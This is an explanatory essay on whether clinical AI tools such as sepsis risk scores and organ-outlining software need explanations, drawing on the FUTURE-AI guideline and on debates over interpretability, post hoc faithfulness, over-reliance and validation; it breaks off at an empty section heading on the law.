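# Deciding whether a clinical AI tool needs explanations

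## The decision and the terms it uses

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to inform patient care, for example by detecting disease in an image or scoring a patient's risk. Some tools show only the model's result, while others add an explanation, which is information about why the model gave that result. The team building a tool has to decide whether to include explanations, for whom and in what form, and the answer depends a good deal on what the tool does.

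Some AI tools outline the liver on a CT scan so that a radiotherapy team can keep the beam away from it. The person checking the outline can see at once whether it follows the edge of the organ and redraw it where it doesn't, so knowing why the model put the line there would add little. Another tool might use a hospital patient's vital signs and blood results to estimate a 40% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can't tell from the screen or at the bedside whether 40% is right. Waiting doesn't settle it either, because a patient with a 40% risk may develop sepsis or stay well. Someone with records of several hundred patients could check whether about 40 in every 100 with that score developed sepsis, but the doctor has only one patient and must decide now about antibiotics.

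Both tools have the same parts. The model is a program that has learned from past cases to turn inputs, such as a scan or a set of blood results, into an output. The AI advice is the output that the tool displays, such as an outline, a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended treatment. The end user is the person who acts on that advice, usually a clinician and sometimes a patient.

Writers on medical AI disagree about what counts as explanation. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review of what makes health professionals accept such tools, includes the certainty of an output. But a margin of ten points either way on the sepsis score shows the doctor how certain the score is, not what produced it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, objects to a similarly broad use of "explainability" that covers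 data records, audits and comparisons between patient groups. A hospital that wants to know whether the sepsis tool works as well for women as for men needs error rates for each group, which an explanation of a single score can't provide.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see how it turns inputs into outputs. A sepsis score that adds two points for a fast heart rate and three for low blood pressure is interpretable, since a nurse can work it out on paper. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges designers to build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. In her view, no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but the designer has usually constrained the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects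 what experts already know. One such constraint is monotonicity. For example, the designer might require that the predicted risk never fall as lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, rises.

A black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow. According to Rudin, this may be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. The difference matters to a hospital because a vendor can disclose a secret formula, which may turn out to be ten lines long, but a network with millions of parameters would still be unreadable even if a contract required the vendor to disclose it.

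Any explanation of a black box has to be post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the model has been trained. Its value depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what drove the model's output. Suppose the sepsis model relies on how often nurses take readings, because staff take more readings from patients they are worried about. If the post hoc method points to a high temperature instead, the doctor gets a sensible medical reason that had little to do with the score.

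Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong," because an explanation that matched it in every case would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. This argument is strong against explanations that imitate a complicated model with a simpler one, but weaker against methods that calculate from the model's own structure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method for models made of decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the inputs. The method divides each prediction exactly among the inputs, so the shares add up to the model's output. However, the user sees only these shares, and a few dozen of them leave out most of the detail in a model with a thousand trees.

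A readable model may also misrepresent the disease. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model, one of the easiest kinds to read, began to give weight to inputs that did not affect the outcome. This could happen even when the linear model predicted as accurately as a tree-based one.

### Global and local explanations

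A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all patients. For the sepsis tool, it might be a list of inputs ranked by importance, with lactate at the top and age near the bottom, or a curve showing how the predicted risk rises as blood pressure falls. A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for one patient. It might start from the average risk on the ward, say 12%, then add 15 percentage points for this patient's lactate, 9 for blood pressure and 4 for heart rate, giving a predicted risk of 40%. These figures describe the model's arithmetic and do not establish that the lactate has anything to do with an infection.

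Different people want different kinds of explanation. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, from the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes a workshop discussion in which global explanations appeared more useful to regulators and policymakers, and local ones more relevant to clinicians. The systematic review of health professionals also found that they care more about local explanations.

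Researchers use the word "global" in three senses. Many use it in the sense just given, for a description of the whole model. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, which reports two experiments with a simulated diagnostic system, uses "global" in a similar sense, for an explanation of the diagnostic process, and "local" for a justification of one diagnosis.

Lundberg and colleagues build a global explanation of a model by computing a local explanation for every patient in a dataset and then combining them. This keeps detail that a single ranking would average away. With data on 14,407 people and 79 inputs, they identified risk factors for death that were rare in the population but had a large effect on the few people who had them. Such a summary also depends on which patients are in the dataset. If very few are pregnant women, the summary will show little about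 how the model makes predictions for them.

In some work on chest radiographs, a "global" explanation shows the patient's image beside a typical training image of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool found the two similar. The note gives one general fact about the tool, that it works by comparison, but the display concerns one patient and doesn't show how the model behaves on others. A trial that compares "global" with "local" explanations may therefore be comparing two ways of presenting a single case. If so, its result would have little bearing on whether a hospital should ask for a description of the whole model.

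### Following advice and rejecting it

Explanations matter for safety because they can change what users do with an AI tool's advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates both from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, while reliance is behaviour that they can observe case by case. The two can differ, since a doctor may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway. A design team should want users to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts everything from a highly accurate tool will be right most of the time without doing this.

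One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This is less of a risk with the liver outline because the evidence against a bad outline is on the screen, though a hurried user can still approve it. With the sepsis score, the doctor has to look elsewhere for contrary evidence, and a plausible explanation may make that seem unnecessary.

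Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only when the user's first decision was correct, the advice was wrong, and the user then switched. If a doctor misses a pneumonia, sees that a tool missed it too, and sends the patient home, she has over-relied under the broad definition but not the narrow one, because her first decision was already wrong. Rates from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

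Both definitions require advice that is either right or wrong, which a 40% risk estimate for one patient is not. Someone first has to turn the estimate into a recommendation, such as "treat for sepsis", and then establish whether it was correct. Researchers can do this in a vignette study, where clinicians judge cases presented as text or images instead of treating patients, because the researchers choose the cases and know the answers in advance.

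### What the FUTURE-AI guideline asks

*FUTURE-AI*, a guideline for trustworthy healthcare AI, sets out when the decision about explanations should happen. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published it in the BMJ in February 2025 on behalf of 117 experts from 50 countries. Its name stands for six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

The group used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment in rounds until their views converge. The process took eight rounds over two years. Small working groups from five European medical-imaging projects produced 55 draft recommendations. A survey of a larger panel cut these to 22, dropping in particular those that prescribed specific methods. Later rounds widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare and brought the total to 30. In the final vote, each of the 30 passed with under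 5% disagreement. The experts strongly agreed, but the vote didn't test whether tools built this way serve patients better. The group also lacked the funding to involve patients and the public directly, although they are among the possible recipients of explanations.

Two of the 30 recommendations concern explanations. "Explainability 1" belongs to the design phase, before anyone trains a model. The team should establish with end users and experts in the field "if explainability is required for the AI tool". If it is, they should settle three matters:

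- the goal of the explanations, for instance a global description of the model or a local explanation of each output
- the most suitable technical approach
- the limitations to anticipate and monitor, for which the guideline's example is over-reliance by end users on the AI decision

The "if" is easy to miss because the principle above it is worded more firmly and states that medical AI tools should provide clinically meaningful information about the logic behind their decisions. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* cites the guideline as suggesting that medicine needs explainable AI, then in the next sentence as not mandating it and only recommending a discussion before development. The second reading fits both the text of the recommendation and the guideline's practical steps, which treat explanation as unnecessary for outlining an image but critical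 for diagnosis.

"Explainability 2" is the recommendation that the team test the explanations, by computation for correctness and with end users for their effect on satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. The experts graded every recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research tools and once for tools meant for clinical use. For both kinds of tool, they rated deciding whether explanations are needed as "highly recommended" but testing them as only "recommended".

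That result is odd compared with the rest of the list. For tools meant for clinical use, the experts highly recommend evaluating fairness, robustness, usability, and clinical utility and safety. On these ratings, explanations are the only item that a team should evaluate but may treat as less urgent. Perhaps the experts were thinking of the many tools that will have no explanations to test. The usability tests should also look for automation bias, so a team that runs them might catch over-reliance. But a team could meet every "highly recommended" item and still release explanations whose faithfulness nobody had checked.

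### Why the choice comes early

The decision first limits the type of model developers can use. They can't make a black box interpretable after training it, because they have to constrain the model's form during training. Post hoc explanation methods also depend on the type of model. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods, which query a model repeatedly, would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data with acceptable precision, and more than three years to include interactions between inputs. Their own method made these calculations practical, but it works only on tree-based models.

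The data also limit the options. In that 2019 study, tree models did better than linear models and neural networks on the three medical datasets, all of them tables in which each column had a meaning of its own, such as a blood result. Neural networks were the better choice for images. The sepsis team may therefore be able to choose a model that is easier to explain and lose little accuracy, while a team working on scans may not. A local explanation also needs inputs that a doctor can interpret. She can check reasons based on heart rate and lactate against the patient's condition, but she can't do this with a list of unnamed statistical features. A tool that justifies its output with similar past cases needs a store of such cases and permission to show them.

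*A glossary of main terms used in the FUTURE-AI guideline* defines an AI tool as the model plus a user interface, and explanations take up space in that interface and time in the consultation. They also change how the tool is trialled. To learn whether explanations help or mislead, a team has to compare users who see them with users who see only the advice, and include cases where the advice is wrong. This affects how many clinicians and cases the team must recruit. Explanations may also affect safety documentation. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence from explanations to the safety documents that the British health service already uses, with a simulated sepsis warning system as its worked example.

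Lekadir and colleagues warn that teams that adopt the guideline's principles only after development often have to make costly changes to large parts of a tool's architecture. They give no figures, and the warning covers all six principles together. It is plausible for explanations, since changing that decision late could mean a new model, new data, a new screen and a second trial.

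## What explanations are for, and whether they are necessary

The FUTURE-AI guideline recommends that a team settle the goal of its explanations before it builds the tool. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the reasons writers on medical AI have given for explainability, including better quality, detection of bias, sounder decisions, patient autonomy, trust, fairness, and responsibility when something goes wrong. Different people hold these goals, so an explanation that satisfies a developer looking for a fault may be useless to a patient who doubts her diagnosis, and vice versa.

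Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, treated explainability as a medical, legal, ethical and societal matter as well as a technical one. Others have attacked the idea that medical AI must be explainable, and Hildt describes two opposed camps whose dispute remains unresolved, partly for lack of data. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, collected seven criticisms and answered each. According to these criticisms:

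- the methods may be wrong
- users misread explanations
- nobody has an objective measure of a good explanation
- explanations work in aggregate but not for individuals
- clinical evidence is the proper test of a tool
- medicine can't give up accuracy for clarity
- explanations don't suit every user

They conclude that none of the seven is a decisive reason to stop looking for better methods. This claim is weaker than their title suggests, because they also concede that the field may be too immature for guidelines to require particular methods. The critics, too, mostly object to a blanket requirement. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, and what they still dispute depends on the goal.

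| Goal | Who has it | Kind of explanation | What else could serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | Developers, auditors, regulators | Mainly global, with local ones for cases that went wrong | External validation, results by subgroup, monitoring after release |
| Checking a single output | The clinician using the tool | Local | Further tests, warnings about unfamiliar patients |
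| Justifying trust in the tool | Clinicians, hospitals, regulators | Mainly global | External validation, clinical trials, a record of use |
| Informing patients and letting them contest a decision | Patients, and the clinicians who answer them | Mainly local | Documentation, discussion of options, a second opinion |
| Assigning responsibility | Hospitals, courts, injured patients | Local for one error, global for a design fault | Logs, a statement of intended use, staff training |

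External validation means testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

### Finding faults in a model

A model can learn a pattern that is real in its training data but would harm patients if a hospital acted on it. In a well-known example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the asthma patients' risk look low. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, an article in the BMJ, treats such mistakes as a warning against naively accepting a black box's output.

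A global explanation could expose this fault, for instance by showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Validation might miss it, because the forecast was accurate for patients who received the usual care. A test at another hospital with the same admission policy would probably have shown good results, even among people with asthma. A table of average predicted risk for each diagnosis would also have revealed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include asthma. With a global explanation, developers may find a pattern they weren't looking for.

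The example is limited, though, because the score was a sound forecast of deaths under usual care and became dangerous only when someone wanted to use it for a different decision. Stating clearly what the score predicts and which decisions the developers have tested it for would help prevent such misuse, even without an explanation of the model.

Some of the strongest critics of explanations accept their use for auditing models. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explanations. But in a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi favoured using explanations to audit and monitor models. She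 added that knowing how a model works is not enough to reveal a bias, because the auditor must also know what biases the clinical data contain. In the asthma case, for example, recognising the problem required knowing about the admission policy.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar exception for researchers, who can approximate a black box in many ways and treat each approximation as a hypothesis to test. A wrong explanation does little harm here because it wastes only a few hours of a developer's time.

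There is also an economic argument for explanations. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful. If an explanation reveals that a model relies on something clinically implausible, the developer can discard the model before recruiting anyone. Explanations might also show which patient characteristics the trial should balance between its groups. This seems right, but a plausible explanation doesn't give comparable assurance that a model works, so the savings come only from discarding models whose explanations look implausible.

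Explanations can complement the error rates for each group, which a hospital needs in any case. If those rates show that a model performs poorly for older women, an explanation may suggest why, such as that doctors order a particular test less often for them. But publishing explanations carries a privacy risk that publishing error rates mostly avoids. Cinà and colleagues note that explanations can leak clues about whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

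### Checking a single output

A clinician, by contrast, has to decide whether to follow one piece of advice about one patient. A local explanation is meant to let her compare the model's reasons with what she knows and reject the advice when the reasons are bad.

This should sometimes work when the doctor has information about an input that the model lacks. In the example of the 40% sepsis score, 15 points came from a high lactate. The doctor may know that the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate without any infection. If the model had no information about the seizure, she has good grounds to discount the score. When she has no such knowledge, a faithful account of the arithmetic gives her little help in judging whether 40% is right.

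According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues object that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the individual case and fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mostly to images. If a method highlights the region of a scan where a doctor sees a kidney, she can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. The objection is weaker for health records, where inputs such as glucose have a clear meaning.

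They also describe how explanations would fit ordinary practice. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a CT scan that seems to show an infected mass in a patient whose blood has no raised markers of infection. The model's reasons would be one more thing to weigh. A doctor might distrust the output if the model treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless. If several doctors report the same odd reason, the hospital may discover a fault that affects many patients.

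Babic and colleagues think that post hoc explanations are more likely to mislead, because they may be unfaithful and leave the user with a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that people build stories out of fragments, and they cite medicine's long history of abandoned treatments as evidence that this is dangerous. A simple rationale may make a doctor overconfident in advice she would otherwise have questioned.

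This criticism has two parts that need different remedies. An explanation may be unfaithful, which a better method or an interpretable model could fix. People also misuse faithful explanations. Cinà and colleagues compare this misuse to that of p-values, which researchers widely misunderstand without anyone concluding that science should abandon significance tests. They recommend training users and designing interfaces with known biases in mind. The comparison shows that misuse alone isn't a sufficient reason to give up a method. It offers less reassurance on a hospital ward, where a doctor has minutes to act and no reviewer checks her interpretation before the patient gets the drug.

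A tool can also help with a single output in other ways. In her talk, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because its training data included few people like this patient. Such a warning addresses the doctor's question more directly than a list of influential inputs does, but it is hard to build. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded that estimates of a model's uncertainty do not reliably flag unfamiliar patients in tables of medical data.

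Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, as an alternative to explaining the model. Their example is a decision aid that parents expecting an extremely premature baby can use with a neonatologist to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. But the proposal comes close to a local explanation, because a doctor who lowers the lactate figure and sees the sepsis score fall has learned something about why the score was high.

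### Justifying trust in the tool

Hospitals won't benefit from an accurate tool if staff ignore it, and many people think staff ignore tools because the tools don't explain their outputs. A trial in Copenhagen makes this cause plausible but doesn't establish it. Hildt describes a tool that transcribed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it suspected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, though a smaller share of its alerts were real arrests. The researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls, and dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those working alone.

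In an analysis that Hildt cites, Amann and colleagues suggest that explanations could increase trust and compliance. This is plausible, but no study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Hildt mentions poor communication and training as possible causes, along with the false alarms. If false alarms were the cause, a persuasive explanation could lead dispatchers to send ambulances to people who don't need them.

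The example also shows that getting people to trust a tool differs from giving them good grounds for trust. Philosophers have concentrated on the grounds. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend "computational reliabilism", the view that a doctor is justified in believing a tool's results if a reliable process produced them. They reason that a tool that has succeeded because it is reliable is more likely to keep succeeding than one that has succeeded by luck. In their imagined example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. Staff may still trust a given dose because the system has been right most of the time, for reasons that will continue to hold.

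To decide whether a process is reliable, they adopt four indicators that Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
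- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. A heatmap or decision tree meant to show how a black box works comes from a second algorithm. Users understand this algorithm no better than the first, so the problem of opacity remains. The argument is fair for post hoc methods, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. It is also in tension with reliabilism. If a dosing system can be trusted because of its record, an explanation method could presumably be trusted if it repeatedly gave faithful results in tests.

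Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They first say that reliabilism does not require it, then propose it as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If transparency is necessary, an opaque tool's reliability could not be established even with an excellent record. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of the arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledged that their critics commonly questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

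Even a justified belief in a result does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a reliable tool that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the antibiotics have side effects. They can agree about the risk and the tool's reliability, and an explanation of the score wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

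Reliability also varies between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A good record elsewhere is therefore useful evidence, but a hospital also needs results from patients like its own.

The critics' alternative also has a practical weakness, because a hospital can't rely on clinical trials in place of explanations if the vendor has run none. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed trials, at least of riskier tools, and to test how each tool performs when its intended users operate it. They reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

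### Informing patients and letting them contest a decision

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, start from what patients want to know. They draw on the philosopher John Passmore, who held that an explanation has to remove a particular puzzlement. If an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" is true but explains nothing, because the adult already knew it. Similarly, a patient who asks why she needs a contrast agent for her ultrasound may be told how it reflects sound, when she wanted to know whether her doctor suspects cancer and what the side effects are.

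They describe three kinds of puzzlement that are likely to follow a serious diagnosis. Some patients want to know how certain the diagnosis is before they make a major decision. They need to hear how accurate the AI advice is and why the clinician followed it or set it aside. Others are surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received a different diagnosis. They need a contrastive explanation of why the evidence points to one condition and not the other. A third group is suspicious. They may worry about commercial interests or about whether the staff know how to use the tool, so the clinician has to find out what the worry is before answering it.

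Explanations from current methods can contribute to these answers but are rarely enough on their own. According to Ploug and Holm, most AI systems work upwards from the data to a classification without comparing possible diagnoses, so they offer little help in answering "why not the other disease?". Clinicians look for the diagnosis that best explains the signs and symptoms, which involves considering the alternatives. The account patients hear is also likely to have been simplified twice, first by the method, which reduces the model to a few influential inputs, and then by the clinician, who puts those inputs into ordinary language.

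LIME, a popular post hoc method, approximates a model around a particular prediction and indicates how much each feature contributed to it, as Hildt explains. Ploug and Holm therefore go too far when they write that most widely used methods, including LIME, describe the system in general and not the individual case. A patient could get an account of her own result, though perhaps not a faithful one. The rest of their argument still holds, since a suspicious patient can't learn from a list of contributing features who paid for the tool or whether anyone tested it for racial bias, but she can learn this from documentation.

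Contesting a decision requires more than understanding it. A patient who thinks her diagnosis is wrong wants someone to reconsider it, and Ploug and Holm suggest that this may sometimes involve a right to a second opinion. In their view, the patient's grounds usually concern her own case and rarely depend on an explanation of the model. Their paper does include an exception, in which a patient learns that a certain investigation matters to the model and realises she never had it. An explanation that names the inputs could expose such an error, but so could a list of the data the tool used about her.

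Some ethicists fear that opaque advice will bring back paternalism. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems. A doctor could then be bound to advice that she can't discuss with the patient in any depth. Durán and Jongsma attribute the problem to a lack of choice. A tool that ranks treatments by added years of life fails a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering, whether or not it explains its ranking. The tool should instead show several suitable treatments, and the patient should hear about the risks and side effects of each. This seems correct about treatment, but it helps less with a diagnosis, where the patient isn't choosing between options and wants to know what is true.

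Ploug and Holm expect that many patients, perhaps most, will trust their clinician and ask for no explanation. They based their list of likely questions on argument rather than a survey, so a team should check it with its own patients. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, propose defining minimal criteria of explainability that serve the different groups involved. A team could adapt that idea by listing what each group must be able to find out, then deciding which items need an explanation of the model.

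### Assigning responsibility

When a patient is harmed after a clinician follows AI advice, someone has to work out who was at fault. One argument for explanations is that a doctor can't be responsible for a result she doesn't understand, which would leave a "responsibility gap". Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for how they use them.

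Cinà and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from hospital machines. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography equipment, and that hospitals require them to know something about its inner workings because it can fail in ways the operator must control. The two positions are compatible if the required knowledge is about failure. An operator has to recognise a bad image and know what causes it, but she doesn't need an explanation of how the scanner produced each image. For an AI tool, the equivalent might be training in the kinds of patient for whom it performs badly. But a mistaken risk score is often harder to spot than a blurred scan, because it looks like any other number.

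Investigators have a stronger claim to explanations than users do, because they need to trace what happened. Babic and colleagues accept this for interpretable models, where anyone with the inputs can repeat the calculation, but they think post hoc explanations may obscure the source of an error. Modern tools may also chain several black-box components, so that investigators have to combine partial accounts.

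Much of the tracing can happen without explanations. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of methods and regulation, defines accountability as the degree to which every decision is traceable to a specific version of the model. A log of the version, the inputs, the output and the clinician's response would make decisions traceable in this way. It would also show whether a nurse entered the wrong blood pressure or the model gave a poor answer to correct data. It wouldn't show why the answer was poor, but the manufacturer could investigate by rerunning the stored case.

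Explanations could also shift blame from the manufacturer towards the user. A doctor who saw a list of reasons and followed bad advice has a harder time claiming that she couldn't have known. If those reasons didn't reflect how the tool reached its advice, she would have lost that defence without a fair chance to spot the error. The law on liability is a separate matter, but a design team should at least be aware of this possible shift.

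### The comparison with drugs

The most general argument against requiring explanations is that medicine has never insisted on them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they give lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments helped was enough to justify them. Cinà and colleagues attribute the corresponding argument about AI to McCoy and colleagues' *Believing in Black Boxes*, which holds that the first aim is to have interventions that work and that explaining them is secondary.

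Doctors have harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations of how a treatment works. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials undermined the theory. Researchers also had a convincing reason to give high doses of beta-carotene to people at risk of lung cancer, but they had to stop their trial early after more of the treated group developed the disease.

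Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a credence good, meaning a product whose quality the buyer accepts on someone else's authority. They use drugs as an example. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust it because a regulator approved it and other experts scrutinised it.

The obvious objection is that a drug contains the same compound from year to year, while the data given to a model changes. Developers can lock a model so that the same input always gives the same output, but the evidence for the tool can still go out of date as the hospital's data changes. A laboratory may replace its analyser, or staff may start measuring lactate in patients who would not have had the test before. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi asked what would happen when a new disease or a pandemic arrived before anyone had updated the models.

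This difference is real, though smaller than it first appears. Antibiotics lose their effect as bacteria become resistant, and drug trials often exclude the older and sicker patients who later take the drug. More importantly, changing data are a direct reason to keep monitoring a tool after approval, but only an indirect reason to explain it. A hospital detects a decline in accuracy by continuing to compare predictions with outcomes. A global explanation might then help to find the cause, for example by showing that the model relies heavily on a test whose use has changed.

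A second difference is that a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while validation of a model usually measures whether its outputs are correct. A clinician still has to decide how to act on those outputs. On recorded calls, the Copenhagen tool detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but in the trial it did not significantly raise the number that dispatchers identified. Anyone who wants to hold AI tools to the standard used for drugs should therefore ask for trials of people using the tool. Many tools that vendors describe as validated would not meet that standard.

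Doctors may not know how a drug works, but the information that comes with it covers the dose, the approved uses, the interactions and the patients who shouldn't take it. They would rightly refuse a drug that came without this information. Comparable documentation for a sepsis tool would list the wards and age groups the tests covered and show where accuracy fell. That is a reasonable substitute for some explanations.

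Cinà and colleagues also argue that accepting unexplained treatments doesn't make ignorance desirable, and that a team should make a tool transparent if the drawbacks are bearable. They don't think anyone has to choose between evidence and explanation, because every tool needs thorough evaluation, and whether it also needs an explanation depends on its job. Software that speeds up image reconstruction in the background might not need one, while a tool that predicts complications might, if users have to assess the reasons for a risk. Cinà and colleagues also list problems with clinical trials, such as unrepresentative patients and results that date quickly, but these problems don't show that explanations would do better, and they themselves say that explanations can't replace evaluation.

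Two other proposals limit the comparison. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports that Pierce and colleagues distinguish between present and future patients. They hold that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about a present patient, and that the best reason to demand a scientific or causal explanation is that it could improve later care. This view defends the use of opaque tools in daily practice while giving researchers a reason to keep investigating them. However, current methods seldom provide scientific or causal explanations, because showing which inputs changed a score does not explain the disease.

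Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, compare unexplained AI with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors name a condition without knowing its cause. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but don't extend it to every tool that lacks explanations. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who makes an idiopathic diagnosis can usually state the findings that led her to it, which a black box doesn't provide. Their distinction between autonomous tools and others is still useful, because a clinician who makes the final decision can bring in other evidence, a check that autonomous tools lack.

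### Replacing the black box

Rudin's proposal would avoid much of this dispute. If the model is interpretable, developers can read it to find faults, doctors can see how it reached a score, and investigators can repeat the calculation. Cinà and colleagues agree that teams should prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible. They cite a stroke prediction model that was as accurate as the best machine learning method and as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use.

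Babic and colleagues criticize post hoc explanations but largely not interpretable models. They would not require interpretability everywhere, though, because that would mean giving up deep learning and any benefits it offers for images and genetic data. Durán and Jongsma suspect that preferring interpretable models could defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy such models lose, which is sometimes negligible, as in the stroke example.

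*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) reaches a position close to Rudin's, although its title may suggest otherwise. Grote argues that opacity threatens two goals, ensuring that a model works beyond the setting where it was developed and getting good joint decisions from clinicians and machines. He compares three responses to opacity (explainable AI, reliabilism and interpretability by design) and judges the last the most promising. His grounds are practical, so evidence that interpretable models generalise poorly, or that doctors use them badly, would count against his conclusion.

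For some decisions, fairness can justify using an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts kidney damage in order to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients who lose out are entitled to know the rule in advance, so Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy to keep the procedure fair. *"Just" accuracy?* likewise argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. This argument is hard to answer with validation results, because a patient can object to a secret rule even if it is accurate. However, it applies to only part of medicine. For a tool that detects an abnormal heart rhythm, which doesn't ration anything, Babic and colleagues put accuracy first.

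### The factual questions that divide the parties

Fair procedure is partly a matter of values, but much of the remaining disagreement turns on facts that researchers could establish.

The case for explanations depends partly on how faithful they are for the kind of model a team plans to use. Babic and colleagues assume that post hoc explanations will often differ from what drove the output, while Cinà and colleagues expect known failures to guide improvements. If a method proved faithful across realistic cases, the charge that explanations give only ersatz understanding would be much weaker, though people could still misread them.

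Defenders of explanations expect a doctor who sees the tool's reasons to catch more of its mistakes, while critics expect her to accept more of them. Trials that include wrong advice can test this, provided they also count how often doctors reject correct advice, since a display that made doctors doubt everything would also lead them to accept fewer mistakes.

How much less accurate a readable model is than a black box is also an open question. Rudin's position is strongest where the readable model predicts as well, and Babic and colleagues' is strongest where it doesn't. The difference varies with the type of data, so a team has to build both kinds of model and compare them on its own data.

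People who would rely on validation also need to know how quickly tools fail after release and whether monitoring catches the failure in time. Sepsis outcomes are known within days, so a hospital could notice fairly soon if a sepsis tool's performance declined. A tool that predicts cancer over ten years might mislead doctors for a long time before the outcomes revealed it, so inspecting how the model makes its predictions would be one of the few early checks available.

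It isn't clear how much explanations affect acceptance by staff and patients. The Copenhagen researchers could have learned more about staff acceptance by adding a third group of dispatchers who received alerts with reasons. As for patients, Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which people based their acceptance on the tool's reliability, better diagnosis, and trained doctors who remained involved. If larger studies found the same, a team that mainly wanted patients' trust would do better to spend its money on validation and staff training than on explaining the model.

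## What the law requires

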